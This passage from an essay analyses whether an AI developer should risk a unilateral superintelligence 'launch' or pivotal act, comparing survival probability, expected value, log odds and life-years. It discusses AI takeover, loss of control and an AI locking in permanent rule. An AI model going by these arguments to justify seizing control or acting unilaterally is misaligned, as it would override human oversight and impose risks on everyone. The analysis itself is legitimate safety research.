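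The group puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, thinks the plan would still leave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. These are personal judgements, and total catastrophe may not mean quite the same as doom, but they suggest political will could change humanity's chances by tens of percentage points.

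Suppose a pessimist accepts those figures for Plan A but gives humanity only a 1% chance of survival without it. If the plan is 5% likely to be adopted, overall survival is 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 1%, or 5.2%. If it is 20% likely, overall survival is 17.8%. Even 5.2% is slightly better than a launch with a 5% chance of success. But if governments might adopt the plan without the developer's help, these are estimates of default survival, and the pessimist was wrong to put *s* at 1%.

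The developer also shouldn't attribute all of Plan A's benefit to its own help. If its help would raise the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12%, survival is 9.4% if it does nothing and 11.1% if it helps. Helping therefore adds less than 2 percentage points, which is smaller than the 4 points that a launch with a 5% chance of success seems to add to a 1% default chance of survival. Launching is still the worst of the three choices, because a failed launch would also eliminate the 10% chance that governments act without the developer's help.

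Many pessimists would reject the 85%. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that researchers might discover a much more efficient way to build superintelligence, one that could run on modest hardware and so avoid any limits on large data centres. The commenter gave a 98% chance of extinction or loss of human control if the big developers carried on much as before. Even so, instead of proposing a launch, the commenter wanted people to prepare a stricter halt, with limits on sharing AI research, in case enough political will suddenly appeared. This is Ladish's idea of playing to one's outs, with political change as the out.

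## Is maximizing survival probability the same as maximizing expected value?

Every comparison so far has ranked plans by humanity's chance of survival, as if that also ranked them by expected value. If there are only two possible outcomes, it does. Let survival be worth *V* and doom be worth *D*, where *V* is greater than *D*, and let *p* be the chance of survival. Then:

expected value = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*D* = *D* + *p*(*V* − *D*)

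Since *V* − *D* is positive, expected value rises whenever *p* rises. Suppose survival is worth 100 and doom is worth −500 because people suffer so much in it. A 1% chance of survival has an expected value of −494 and a 3% chance has −482, so the launch that triples the chance of survival is still better. The ranking reverses only for someone who thinks humanity's survival would be worse than its end.

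The proof assumes that all surviving futures are equally valuable and that all doomed futures are too. Most of the serious objections are to this assumption. A more common worry is that a cautious person should reject long shots even if there are only two outcomes.

### Does caution favour waiting?

Someone who is risk-averse in the ordinary economic sense would rather have £50 for certain than toss a coin for £100, because the second £50 matters less to them than the first. This kind of risk aversion replaces *V* and *D* with two other numbers, but the number for survival is still higher, so the ranking stays the same. Unlike taking the £50, waiting is a gamble with the same two possible outcomes as launching, so risk aversion is no reason to prefer whichever option has the lower chance of survival.

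The philosopher Lara Buchak allows for a different kind of caution, in which people give the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. For two outcomes, her formula is:

risk-weighted value = *D* + *r*(*p*) × (*V* − *D*)

Here *r* is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which turns a 1% chance of survival into a weight of 0.01% and a 3% chance into 0.09%. Launching still scores higher, as it must for any *r* that always rises with *p*, but its gain is 25 times smaller, down from 2% of *V* − *D* to 0.08%. A developer this cautious would agree that launching is better for survival but might still refuse, because smaller harms, such as breaking a treaty, now outweigh the gain.

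Some people go further and ignore tiny probabilities altogether to avoid fanaticism, which means letting a minuscule chance of an astronomical gain outweigh everything else. Suppose a developer treats any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, and a launch would raise the chance of survival from 1 in a million to 50 in a million. Both chances count as zero, so launching and waiting tie. Other considerations can then decide between them, such as how many years people now alive would have before doom.

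This affects few real pessimists. Even Yampolskiy's figure, the most extreme that Scribner collected, leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival. Preferring a 3% chance to a 1% chance doesn't require fanaticism.

### Bostrom's maxipok rule

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom named the survival rule maxipok, short for maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant the rule for people who are trying to do good impartially. The following year, he argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk. A developer who launches because *q* is greater than *s* is applying maxipok to a single decision.

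An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone. A permanent global tyranny would count, and so would a future in which a misaligned AI took control of everything but kept some humans alive. A launch that led to either would have failed, so *q* must exclude these cases.

Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. He also wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, which is a looser version of the condition in the two-outcome proof.

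In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Assadi doubt that futures divide so neatly. They imagine that small terrorist groups will be able to make weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, countries should form the government, even though doing so lowers expected value from 99% of *V* to 95%.

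They split the effect of any action into its existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of survival, and its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good survival would be. The world government has an existential impact of +1% of *V* and a trajectory impact of −5%, so it does more harm than good.

### How much better must the odds be if the future is worse?

The same method works for a launch. Let *k* be the value of the future after a successful launch, divided by the value of a future that survives by waiting. If every failed launch is fatal and doom is worth zero, launching is better when:

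*kq* > *s*

If surviving by launching leads to a future half as good as surviving by waiting, launching has the higher expected value only when *q* is more than twice *s*. A launch with a 3% chance of survival is still better than waiting with a 1% chance, because half of 3% is 1.5%. But it is worse than waiting with a 2% chance, even though it makes humanity more likely to survive.

| Default survival | Lowest *q* if the future is 95% as good | Lowest *q* if it is half as good | Lowest *q* if it is a fifth as good |
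|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.05% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 80% | Impossible |

Losing 5% of the future's value is enough to make the world government a bad idea, but it hardly matters to a pessimist considering a launch. The loss only matters in worlds that survive, which is all of them under the world government but only 3 in 100 after a launch with a 3% chance of survival. A pessimist can therefore accept the objection to maxipok and still launch, unless launching would make the future far worse or barely improve the odds of survival.

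Harmless failures again make the launch easier to justify. The condition becomes *kq*/(*q* + *d*) > *s*, where *d* is the chance that the launch itself causes doom. The earlier launch, with a 3% chance of success, a 17% chance of causing doom and a 2% default chance of survival, would be worthwhile even if the future it led to were only 14% as good.

*k* might be low because a successful pivotal act leaves one developer with an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else. MacAskill and Assadi worry about lock-in, in which a distribution of power or a set of values becomes effectively permanent. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself exactly and check the copies against backups. MacAskill and Assadi want no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern AGI, and people to have time for moral reflection before anything becomes permanent,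 but a hurried launch by one company would work against both aims.

But *k* could also be greater than 1. If humanity survived by waiting only because governments watched every computer in the world, that future might be the less free of the two. Yudkowsky had this sort of problem in mind when he asked who would run the global dictatorship behind Critch's cooperative plan.

### Would most surviving futures be about equally good?

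Maxipok's defenders can reply that *k* will almost always be close to 1, because nearly all futures are either almost worthless or close to one very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and find the arguments for it weak.

Bostrom suggested that many good enough civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. On this view, a society that achieved 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%. One reason is that very rich people run out of useful things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could end up directing most of their spending. But they may be wrong about what is good and spend everything on, for example, temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not act on it, or deliberately avoid finding out. Whoever controlled the AI after a launch might become such a dictator.

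Another argument is that value has a ceiling and most decent futures would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering and a restored natural environment. It seems common sense not to risk a 99.9% chance of extinction in that world for a 0.1% chance of an even better one. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most decent futures to approach it and high enough that the present world isn't already near it.

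Finally, the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. A civilisation would then either find it or achieve comparatively little. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They cite Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, but they also cite evidence that sensations grow much more slowly than their causes. Even if the claim is true, different groups might control different parts of space. The value of the future could then be any share of the best possible value, depending on how much space was controlled by groups that had found the best use.

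A launch could change the share of resources that survivors devote to the best use. If that share would be 30% after waiting but only 10% after a launch, and everything else were nearly worthless, *k* would be about a third. The launch would then need about three times the default's chance of survival to match its expected value.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, defended the rule by saying that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that critics should show that people would do better by following a different one. That is a fair defence of maxipok as a guide for choosing between careers or charities, where estimating *k* every time would be hopeless. It is less persuasive for a launch, since a developer about to risk everyone's life can take the time to think about what success would look like.

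The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most ways of permanently losing the best futures might leave humanity with less than 10% of the value it could have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, *k* is close to 1 for most launches that count as successes. But the developer then has to consider the future's quality when estimating *q*, and lower *q* to allow for every case in which the AI works and its owners become tyrants.

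Another commenter argued that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. The commenter therefore thought that abandoning maxipok leads towards pivotal acts. A developer who launches because it expects to produce an especially good future imposes its own idea of a good future on everyone else, so a high estimate of *k* deserves more suspicion than a low one.

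### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some possible futures are worse than having no future at all. Suppose doom is worth zero and a launch with a 5% chance of success also adds a 1% chance of an outcome five times as bad as survival is good. Then:

expected value of launching = 0.05 × *V* − 0.01 × 5*V* = 0

Waiting with a 1% chance of survival is worth 0.01*V*, so the developer should wait, even though launching gives humanity five times the chance of survival. More generally, if launching adds a probability *w* of an outcome *m* times as bad as survival is good, it has the higher expected value only when *q* is greater than *s* + *mw*. In the example, the plan would need more than a 6% chance of success.

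The objection requires a reason to think that this AI is more likely to cause extreme suffering than the AIs it would replace. A pessimist already expects other developers to build misaligned AI, which might cause the same suffering. If waiting also carries a 1% chance of that outcome, the two risks cancel and launching has the higher expected value. A successful launch could even reduce the risk by preventing less careful developers from building something worse. One possible reason to think this AI is more dangerous is that an AI that almost shared human values might keep people alive and treat them badly, whereas an indifferent one would kill them.

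Doom's value couldn't affect the ranking when there were only two outcomes, but it does with three, because launching replaces some ordinary doom with other outcomes. If doom is as bad as survival is good, it is worth −*V* instead of zero. Launching then has an expected value of −0.94*V* and waiting has −0.98*V*, so launching becomes the better choice even though the probabilities haven't changed.

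Attitudes to risk can also change the ranking, even among people who agree on the facts. Suppose the launch adds only a 0.5% chance of the terrible outcome, and ordinary doom is again worth zero. Launching is worth 0.025*V* on average and waiting 0.01*V*, so someone who maximizes expected value launches. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person who squares the probabilities of better outcomes values launching at about −0.047*V* and waiting at 0.0001*V*, and so waits. Someone who ignores every chance below 1% disregards the terrible outcome and launches.

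It is hard to put a limit on *m*. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future that uses the whole solar system to support beings in excruciating pain throughout very long lives. Making a wonderful society ten times bigger doesn't obviously make it ten times better, but making a hell ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse. So there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be.

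If value has a ceiling but no floor, and a happy civilisation on one planet is already close to the best possible future, then even a one in 10^22 chance that someone fills the reachable universe with suffering would make humanity's survival bad on average. *V* would be lower than *D*, and the best plan would be the one with the lowest chance of survival. MacAskill and Assadi use this to show that a ceiling on value doesn't support maxipok. Anyone who ignores tiny probabilities avoids the conclusion, but they would also have to ignore equally small chances of good outcomes.

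One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that vast numbers of beings would live lives not worth living, since beings who preferred death could choose it. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. But the argument works only if those beings are free to die, and an AI that controlled everything else might also control whether they could.

### What if other dangers remain?

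A launch might save humanity from misaligned AI and leave it exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Surviving futures can therefore differ in how long they last. The philosopher Toby Ord devised a simple model of this, Tom Adamczewski explained it at greater length, and David Thorstad (2023) extended it in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, and adding these chances together gives:

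expected future centuries = (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

Humanity can expect 4 more centuries if *r* is 20%, and 99 if *r* is 1%. In both cases, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Someone who maximized the probability of permanent survival would therefore be indifferent between the two, although the second future is on average about 25 times as long.

Suppose a launch only destroys the world's GPUs and holds back AI permanently, while other dangers pose a 20% risk per century. A launch with a 5% chance of success is then worth 0.2 expected centuries. Now suppose waiting has a 1% chance of success, but success comes from building strong international institutions that also reduce the other dangers to 1% per century. Waiting is then worth 0.99 expected centuries, almost five times as much as launching. The table shows what the launch would need to achieve to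 match waiting, if every century is equally valuable.

| Other dangers per century after a successful launch | Expected future centuries | Value of a 5% plan, in centuries | Lowest *q* that matches waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 4 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 4.95 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50 | 0.1% |

A plan that removes one danger among many can therefore be worth far less than one that ends the whole dangerous period. If the AI also prevented wars and pandemics, even a 0.1% chance of success could be enough to justify launching it. But an AI that did all this would need a great deal of control, which again raises the risk of permanent tyranny. An AI limited enough to leave people free might not prevent the other dangers.

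### Does pessimism make survival less valuable?

Thorstad uses the model to challenge the common assumption that reducing risk is more valuable when humanity is in more danger. If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, it is worth *f* centuries of human life, however high the risk was. For example, halving this century's risk raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 4.5 if the risk starts at 20% in every century, and from 49 to 49.5 if it starts at 2%.

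Even if later centuries become more valuable, reducing risk is worth far less when risk is high. If a century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at a constant risk of 20% per century, but 49,950 times at 0.2%. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century when the risk starts at 20%.

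A pessimist's best case for reducing risk is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be far safer once it is over. If the danger is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger will end after a weekend, but if it will last a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

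He considers three reasons for expecting the danger to fall soon. Humanity might become wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might settle other planets. He thinks none of these justifies expecting a large enough fall. Settling Mars, for example, would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. He concludes that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, but that pessimism weakens the case for it.

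Thorstad asks how much survival is worth. If launching and waiting led to equally dangerous futures, his argument wouldn't change which was better, but it would make the difference between them smaller. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 5% is worth about 4 centuries if later risk is 1% a century, but only 16 years if it is 20%. Any harm a launch might do along the way, such as starting a war, would then matter much more by comparison.

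He also sets aside the possibility most relevant to a launch, that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power that could manage every danger. He says this raises too many questions for one paper. Someone who supports a launch for that reason can accept everything he says about wisdom, wealth and Mars.

### How sure must one be that danger will continue?

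Carl Shulman, commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, argued that risk would quite probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, settlements in space could survive local disasters, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. He thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach this low-risk state if it survives, and that Thorstad's argument depends on near certainty that it won't.

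A small chance of lasting safety makes a big difference to the expected length of the future. If there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it is only 0.1%, the expected future is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 999, or about 104 centuries. Putting the average risk, about 18%, into the formula gives only 4.6 centuries. The second calculation is wrong because the safe worlds last so much longer than the dangerous ones that they account for almost all of the expected future.

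Another commenter made the related point that the risks in different centuries shouldn't be treated as independent. Someone who expects a sports team to win 30% of its games shouldn't treat each game as a separate 30% chance, because a team that wins most of its early games is probably better than expected. In the same way, worlds that survive for 79 centuries are mostly worlds that were never very dangerous, so their risk in the 80th is probably low too.

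These replies make survival look valuable again, but they don't show that a launch would lead to the safe state. One participant in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* argues that reducing near-term risk may only postpone extinction slightly. Safety would also have to last, because if the risk fell for two centuries and then returned to 20% a century, most of the extra value would disappear.

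Multiplying averages can also overstate a launch's value. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* described this mistake as borrowing value from one kind of world and risk reduction from another. Suppose again that 90% of worlds stay dangerous and 10% become safe, and that a launch raises the chance of survival by 4 percentage points on average. Multiplying that gain by the average future of 104 centuries gives a value of about 4 centuries. But if the launch helps only in the dangerous worlds, because the safe ones would have survived anyway, each rescue adds only 4 centuries on average. The launch is then worth 0.16 centuries, about 26 times less than the first estimate.

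## Should survival be measured in probability or in log odds?

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives may find probability a discouraging measure of progress. In "Death with Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's prospects were so poor that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people stop pinning their hopes on survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in log odds of survival (the logarithm of the odds). A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, even if the percentage barely moves.

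Many readers wondered how much of the post was an April Fools' joke. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the only joking parts were the title, which announced death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and the closing answer, which told worried readers that the whole post was a joke. Yudkowsky meant the pessimism and the advice seriously, though not the literal 0%. The colleague denied that MIRI had given up, and MIRI later listed a search for more promising plans among its main activities in 2021 and 2022. Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's despair. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers put the probability of doom at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

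The new measure was partly a way to stay motivated. As one reader explained, people who face a hopeless task tend to stop trying. Changing their goal does less damage than talking themselves into hope, because a false belief affects their other beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Ladish accepted the log-odds goal for the sake of argument in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, but he found the talk of dignity demotivating.

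### What is one bit worth?

If *p* is the probability of survival, the log odds in bits are:

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each extra bit doubles *p*/(1 − *p*), but the effect on *p* depends on the starting point.

| Survival before | Survival after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 33% | 50% | 17 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
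| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky chose this scale because he thinks the chance of success follows an S-shaped "logistic" curve, which log odds turn into a straight line. One commenter gave a simple model that produces such a curve. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold *T*. The quality is uncertain, with an average of *x* and a logistic distribution (similar to a bell curve) whose spread is *z*. Then, using natural logarithms:

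log odds of survival = (*x* − *T*) / *z*

Improving the research by one unit adds 1/*z* to the log odds, however high the threshold *T* is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree about *T* can therefore agree on how much a piece of research raises the log odds.

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims but liked the scale for this reason. He imagined a breakthrough that cut the risk of doom from 20% to 10% by his own estimate and from 99% to 98% by Yudkowsky's. Gains of 10 percentage points and 1 point sound as if the two disagreed about the breakthrough. In log odds, the gains are 1.2 bits and 1 bit. Another commenter compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes a guess ten times as likely to work, whether there are three dials or ten.

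This agreement depends on the shape of the curve. If research quality follows a normal distribution instead, an improvement that adds 0.23 bits to a 50% chance of survival adds 0.48 bits to a 0.1% chance. The pessimist should then see about twice as much progress as someone who thinks the odds are even.

### When do the two scales disagree?

Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so for a single choice between known probabilities, both measures rank launching and waiting in the same order. They differ on the size of the gain. Raising survival from 1% to 3% adds about 1.6 bits of log odds, as does raising it from 50% to 75%, but the first saves 20 worlds in 1,000 and the second saves 250.

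Probability and log odds can rank options differently when someone averages over several possible chances of survival. A commenter on the post gave an example in which one option is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and the other leaves it with a 0.5% chance for sure. The first option gives a 0.55% chance on average, so it saves 550 worlds in 100,000, while the second saves 500. But the first option's log odds are either −9.96 or −6.63 bits, and their average, −8.30, corresponds to only a 0.32% chance of survival. Someone who averages log odds would therefore choose the second option and save 50 fewer worlds in 100,000.

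This happens because the logarithm is concave, not convex as the commenter said, so spreading out the possibilities lowers the average. Log odds are concave only below 50%, so someone who averages them would be too cautious when humanity was nearly doomed. Above 50% they are convex and the bias reverses, which would make the same person too reckless when humanity was nearly safe. For example, an even chance of 99% or 99.9% survival averages 99.45%, but averaging the log odds gives the equivalent of 99.68%, so this person would prefer the gamble to a sure 99.5%.

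### Why is averaging log odds incoherent?

The gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival amounts to a 0.55% chance overall. In log odds, the gamble beats the sure 0.5% if the developer scores that overall chance, but loses if the developer scores the two possible chances separately and averages the results. The ranking therefore depends on whether the developer does the scoring before or after learning which chance humanity has, even though the same number of worlds survive either way.

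The commenter called the measure incoherent because it conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which *On expected utility* examines. According to the theorem, a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions if and only if the person acts as though maximizing expected utility. When survival and doom are the only outcomes, that means maximizing the plain probability of survival.

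*On expected utility, part 2* uses coin flips to show why someone's choices about the stages of a gamble should match their choice about the whole. Someone who could save one life for certain trades that for a coin flip that saves five on heads. If it lands heads, they trade the five lives for another flip, which saves 15 on heads and nobody on tails. A person who would accept both trades should also accept the whole gamble at the start, a one in four chance of saving 15. But someone who averages log odds can reject a gamble when judging it stage by stage and accept it when judging it as a whole.

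The problem gets worse as the final outcome approaches. Once humanity's fate is certain, the probability of survival is either 0 or 1, and the log odds are minus or plus infinity. Those two values have no meaningful average, so anyone who averages log odds has to measure them at some earlier moment.

Whether a launch looks better than waiting can depend on when the developer calculates the log odds. Suppose a launch has a 3% chance of working. Success would leave humanity with a 99% chance of survival, and failure would leave a chance of one in a million. Before the launch, the overall chance of survival is about 3%, which is better than a 1% chance from waiting. But if the developer averages the log odds that would follow success and failure, the launch gets the same score as a survival chance of less than one in 500,000. Waiting would also score terribly if the developer calculated its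 log odds just before doom or rescue.

### Paying not to know

A developer who averages log odds can have a reason to avoid information. In the commenter's example, the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, which averages to 0.55%. Finding out which is true lowers the developer's average score to the equivalent of a 0.32% chance. By this measure, the developer should accept any plan with a chance above 0.32% if it keeps the answer hidden, even though this could sacrifice more than 200 of the 550 worlds in every 100,000 that would otherwise survive.

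The same mistake would discourage useful safety tests. In the earlier testing example, with default survival at 1%, launching only after a pass raised humanity's chance from 5% to about 5.3%. That chance would be 19% after a pass and 1% after a failure, but averaging the log odds, weighted by the probability of each result, gives the equivalent of only 2.1%. Because this is below the 5% from launching untested, the developer would refuse the test even if it took no time or money.

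### The gambler's reply

A reply in the same thread defended log odds as a short-term guide. Gamblers who expect many more bets stake only a fraction of their money on each one, because losing everything would end the game. Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Staking everything ten times raises the gambler's money by 22% on average, but leaves a 99.9% chance of ending up with nothing. A gambler following the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, would stake 2% of their money on each bet.

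According to the reply, the comparison works for survival under three conditions. People must expect more opportunities to improve the log odds. They must not expect later opportunities that add a large amount of probability regardless of the starting point. And the improvements must be able to continue until survival is likely enough that further ones add less probability. Ten one-bit improvements would raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%, although the first would add only a tenth of a percentage point. The reply's conclusion was that people should aim to maximize absolute probability in the long run.

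The first commenter objected that a rational estimate already allows for the progress one expects, so a pessimist who starts at 0.1% and confidently expects ten more bits should put survival at about 50% today. The commenter still thought log odds could help people improve a plan step by step. Some computer programs solve puzzles in a similar way, repeatedly reducing the number of broken rules even though only a solution that breaks none counts.

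One participant in the discussion of *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* notes that Kelly betting doesn't violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A gambler can coherently value the logarithm of money because having a certain amount of money is an outcome. Survival also differs from gambling in this respect, because a 0.5% chance of survival is only the probability of an outcome.

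### Staking everything on one launch

A launch that kills everyone if it fails is like staking the whole bankroll. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success, and humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if nobody does anything else. Launching adds 2.4 bits of log odds, so a developer who always takes the largest immediate gain would choose it over a project that adds only one bit. But that project leaves time for others, which a launch would rule out. Three one-bit projects would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 7.5%, which is better than launching, though two would raise it only to 3.9%.

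These later projects may never happen. If there is an even chance that all three succeed and otherwise none does, waiting gives a 4.2% chance of survival, and the developer should launch. Waiting is better only if the three projects are at least 62% likely to succeed. The developer needs ordinary probability to make this comparison, and the correct default for the chance of survival from waiting is the figure that includes future work, 4.2% or 7.5%, rather than the original 1%.

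If this is the last opportunity, the gambler's argument gives no reason to hold back. The participant in the Kelly betting discussion thinks the rule should gradually turn into ordinary maximization as the number of remaining rounds falls to one, and points out that a fixed logarithmic scale doesn't do this. For a single final launch, the developer must again ask whether *q* is greater than *s*.

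Yudkowsky doubts that people who think they have reached this point are usually right. In his post, he imagines someone who insists on acting as if a clever scheme will work, because everyone is dead if it doesn't. He replies that people seldom stop at one such assumption. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each 10% likely, it is relevant to only one world in 1,000. He adds that such schemes are usually harmful and divert resources from work that would prepare humanity for unexpected good luck. He thinks a scheme in an untested field that seems to have a 40% chance of working has practically no chance.

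### What if the pessimist is wrong?

Another commenter pointed out that someone who maximizes the probability of survival has a reason to favour actions that help if the pessimists are wrong, because the same effort can raise that probability much more when it is closer to 50%. Someone who maximizes log odds doesn't have this reason, because a gain of one bit counts the same whatever the starting probability.

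Suppose that, in the earlier two-world example, one project adds one bit of log odds only in the milder world, raising survival there from 60% to 75%, and another adds one bit only in the pessimist's world, raising survival there from 1% to about 2%. If the milder world is 10% likely, the first project adds 1.5 percentage points to the average probability of survival and the second adds about 0.9, but the second adds nine times as much to the average log odds. Measured in probability, the first project is better whenever the milder world is more than about 6% likely.

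Yudkowsky seems to accept that a bit of log odds can be worth more at some times than at others. He says he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort matters more where the success curve is steep. Christiano thinks log odds are a good way for pessimists to prepare for positive surprises. His claim holds for a project that adds a bit in both worlds. If the milder world is 10% likely, such a project adds about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of survival, and more than half of that comes from the milder world, which the pessimist doesn't expect.

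A launch, by contrast, may help in one world and do harm in the other. In the two-world example, it raises the log odds of survival by 2 bits in the pessimist's world (from 1% to 4%) and lowers them by 1.2 bits in the milder one (from 60% to 40%). A developer who averages these changes, weighted by the likelihood of each world, would launch if the milder world were less than 64% likely. Averaging the changes in probability instead would lower that threshold to 13%.

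## What changes when the years of people now alive are counted?

A failed launch shortens people's lives even if doom was certain. If doom would otherwise have come in ten years, eight billion people lose up to ten years of life each. In every calculation so far, those years have had a value of zero.

To include them, let *T* be the number of years until doom if the developer waits, which here means never launching. Let *L* be the number of years that people now alive can expect once the danger is over. If the developer waits, each person gets *T* years and then has a chance *s* of getting *L* more. If the developer launches, each person has a chance *q* of getting *L* years and otherwise dies at once. Launching gives people more years on average when:

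*qL* > *T* + *sL*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives:

*q* > *s* + *T*/*L*

The launch therefore has to beat default survival by a margin of *T*/*L*, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Years until doom | Margin if survivors get 40 years | Margin if they get 100 years | Margin if they get 1,400 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 75 | 30 | 2.1 |

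The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left to live. Bostrom's figure for a world in which AI has ended ageing is 1,400 years.

With ordinary lifespans, some chance of survival is no longer always better than none. Someone certain of doom in ten years should refuse a launch with a 20% chance of success, because it would give each person an average of 8 more years instead of 10. The launch that triples humanity's chance of survival, from 1% to 3%, gives people more years than waiting only if doom is less than about ten months away. If success gave each person 1,400 more years, the same launch would be worthwhile with doom up to 28 years away.

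Harmless failures help here too. If *d* is again the probability that the launch itself causes doom, the condition becomes:

*q*/(*q* + *d*) > *s* + *T*/*L*

In the earlier example, with *q* at 3%, *d* at 17% and *s* at 2%, the left-hand side is 15%. If doom is ten years away, the right-hand side is 27% with 40-year lifespans and 2.7% with 1,400-year ones. For the launch to break even, survivors would need to expect at least 77 years of life.

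These formulas assume that nobody dies of anything else before doom, that every year is worth the same, and that *L* is the same whether the danger ends now or later. The last assumption is reasonable if medicine has stopped ageing but wrong for ordinary lives, since someone with 40 years left today will have only 30 left in ten years. Correcting it shrinks the margin to (1 − *s*)*T*/*L*, but the correction makes little difference when *s* is small.

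The formulas also leave out everyone who hasn't been born. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, more than a million for each person alive today. If a developer counts 70 years for each of them, the margin for a ten-year wait shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, and the launch's chance of success again needs only to exceed the chance of surviving by default. The years before doom affect the decision only if the developer gives future people very little weight.

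### When the default is ordinary death

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks when a launch would be best for people now alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, while an impersonal view also counts people who may never exist. In Bostrom's default case, without superintelligence, humanity survives but people go on dying of disease and old age, about 170,000 a day. He therefore compares a launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where the player starts out healthy.

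In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

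(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below 97.1%. The rule is the same as before, except that *s* is zero and people die ordinary deaths after 40 years instead of dying from doom. A launch with a 3% chance of success just meets this condition, giving people 42 years on average instead of 40.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that a successful launch would make life better as well as longer. If each year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year now, the highest acceptable risk would be 98.6%, and if it were worth ten times as much, 99.7%. But if the AI only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, without making it better, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

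The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the extra years. One reader of the paper asked why billionaires wouldn't keep the treatments for themselves. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and everyone else still got 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one person in a hundred got 1,400 years, the limit would fall to 25%.

### How long should the patient wait?

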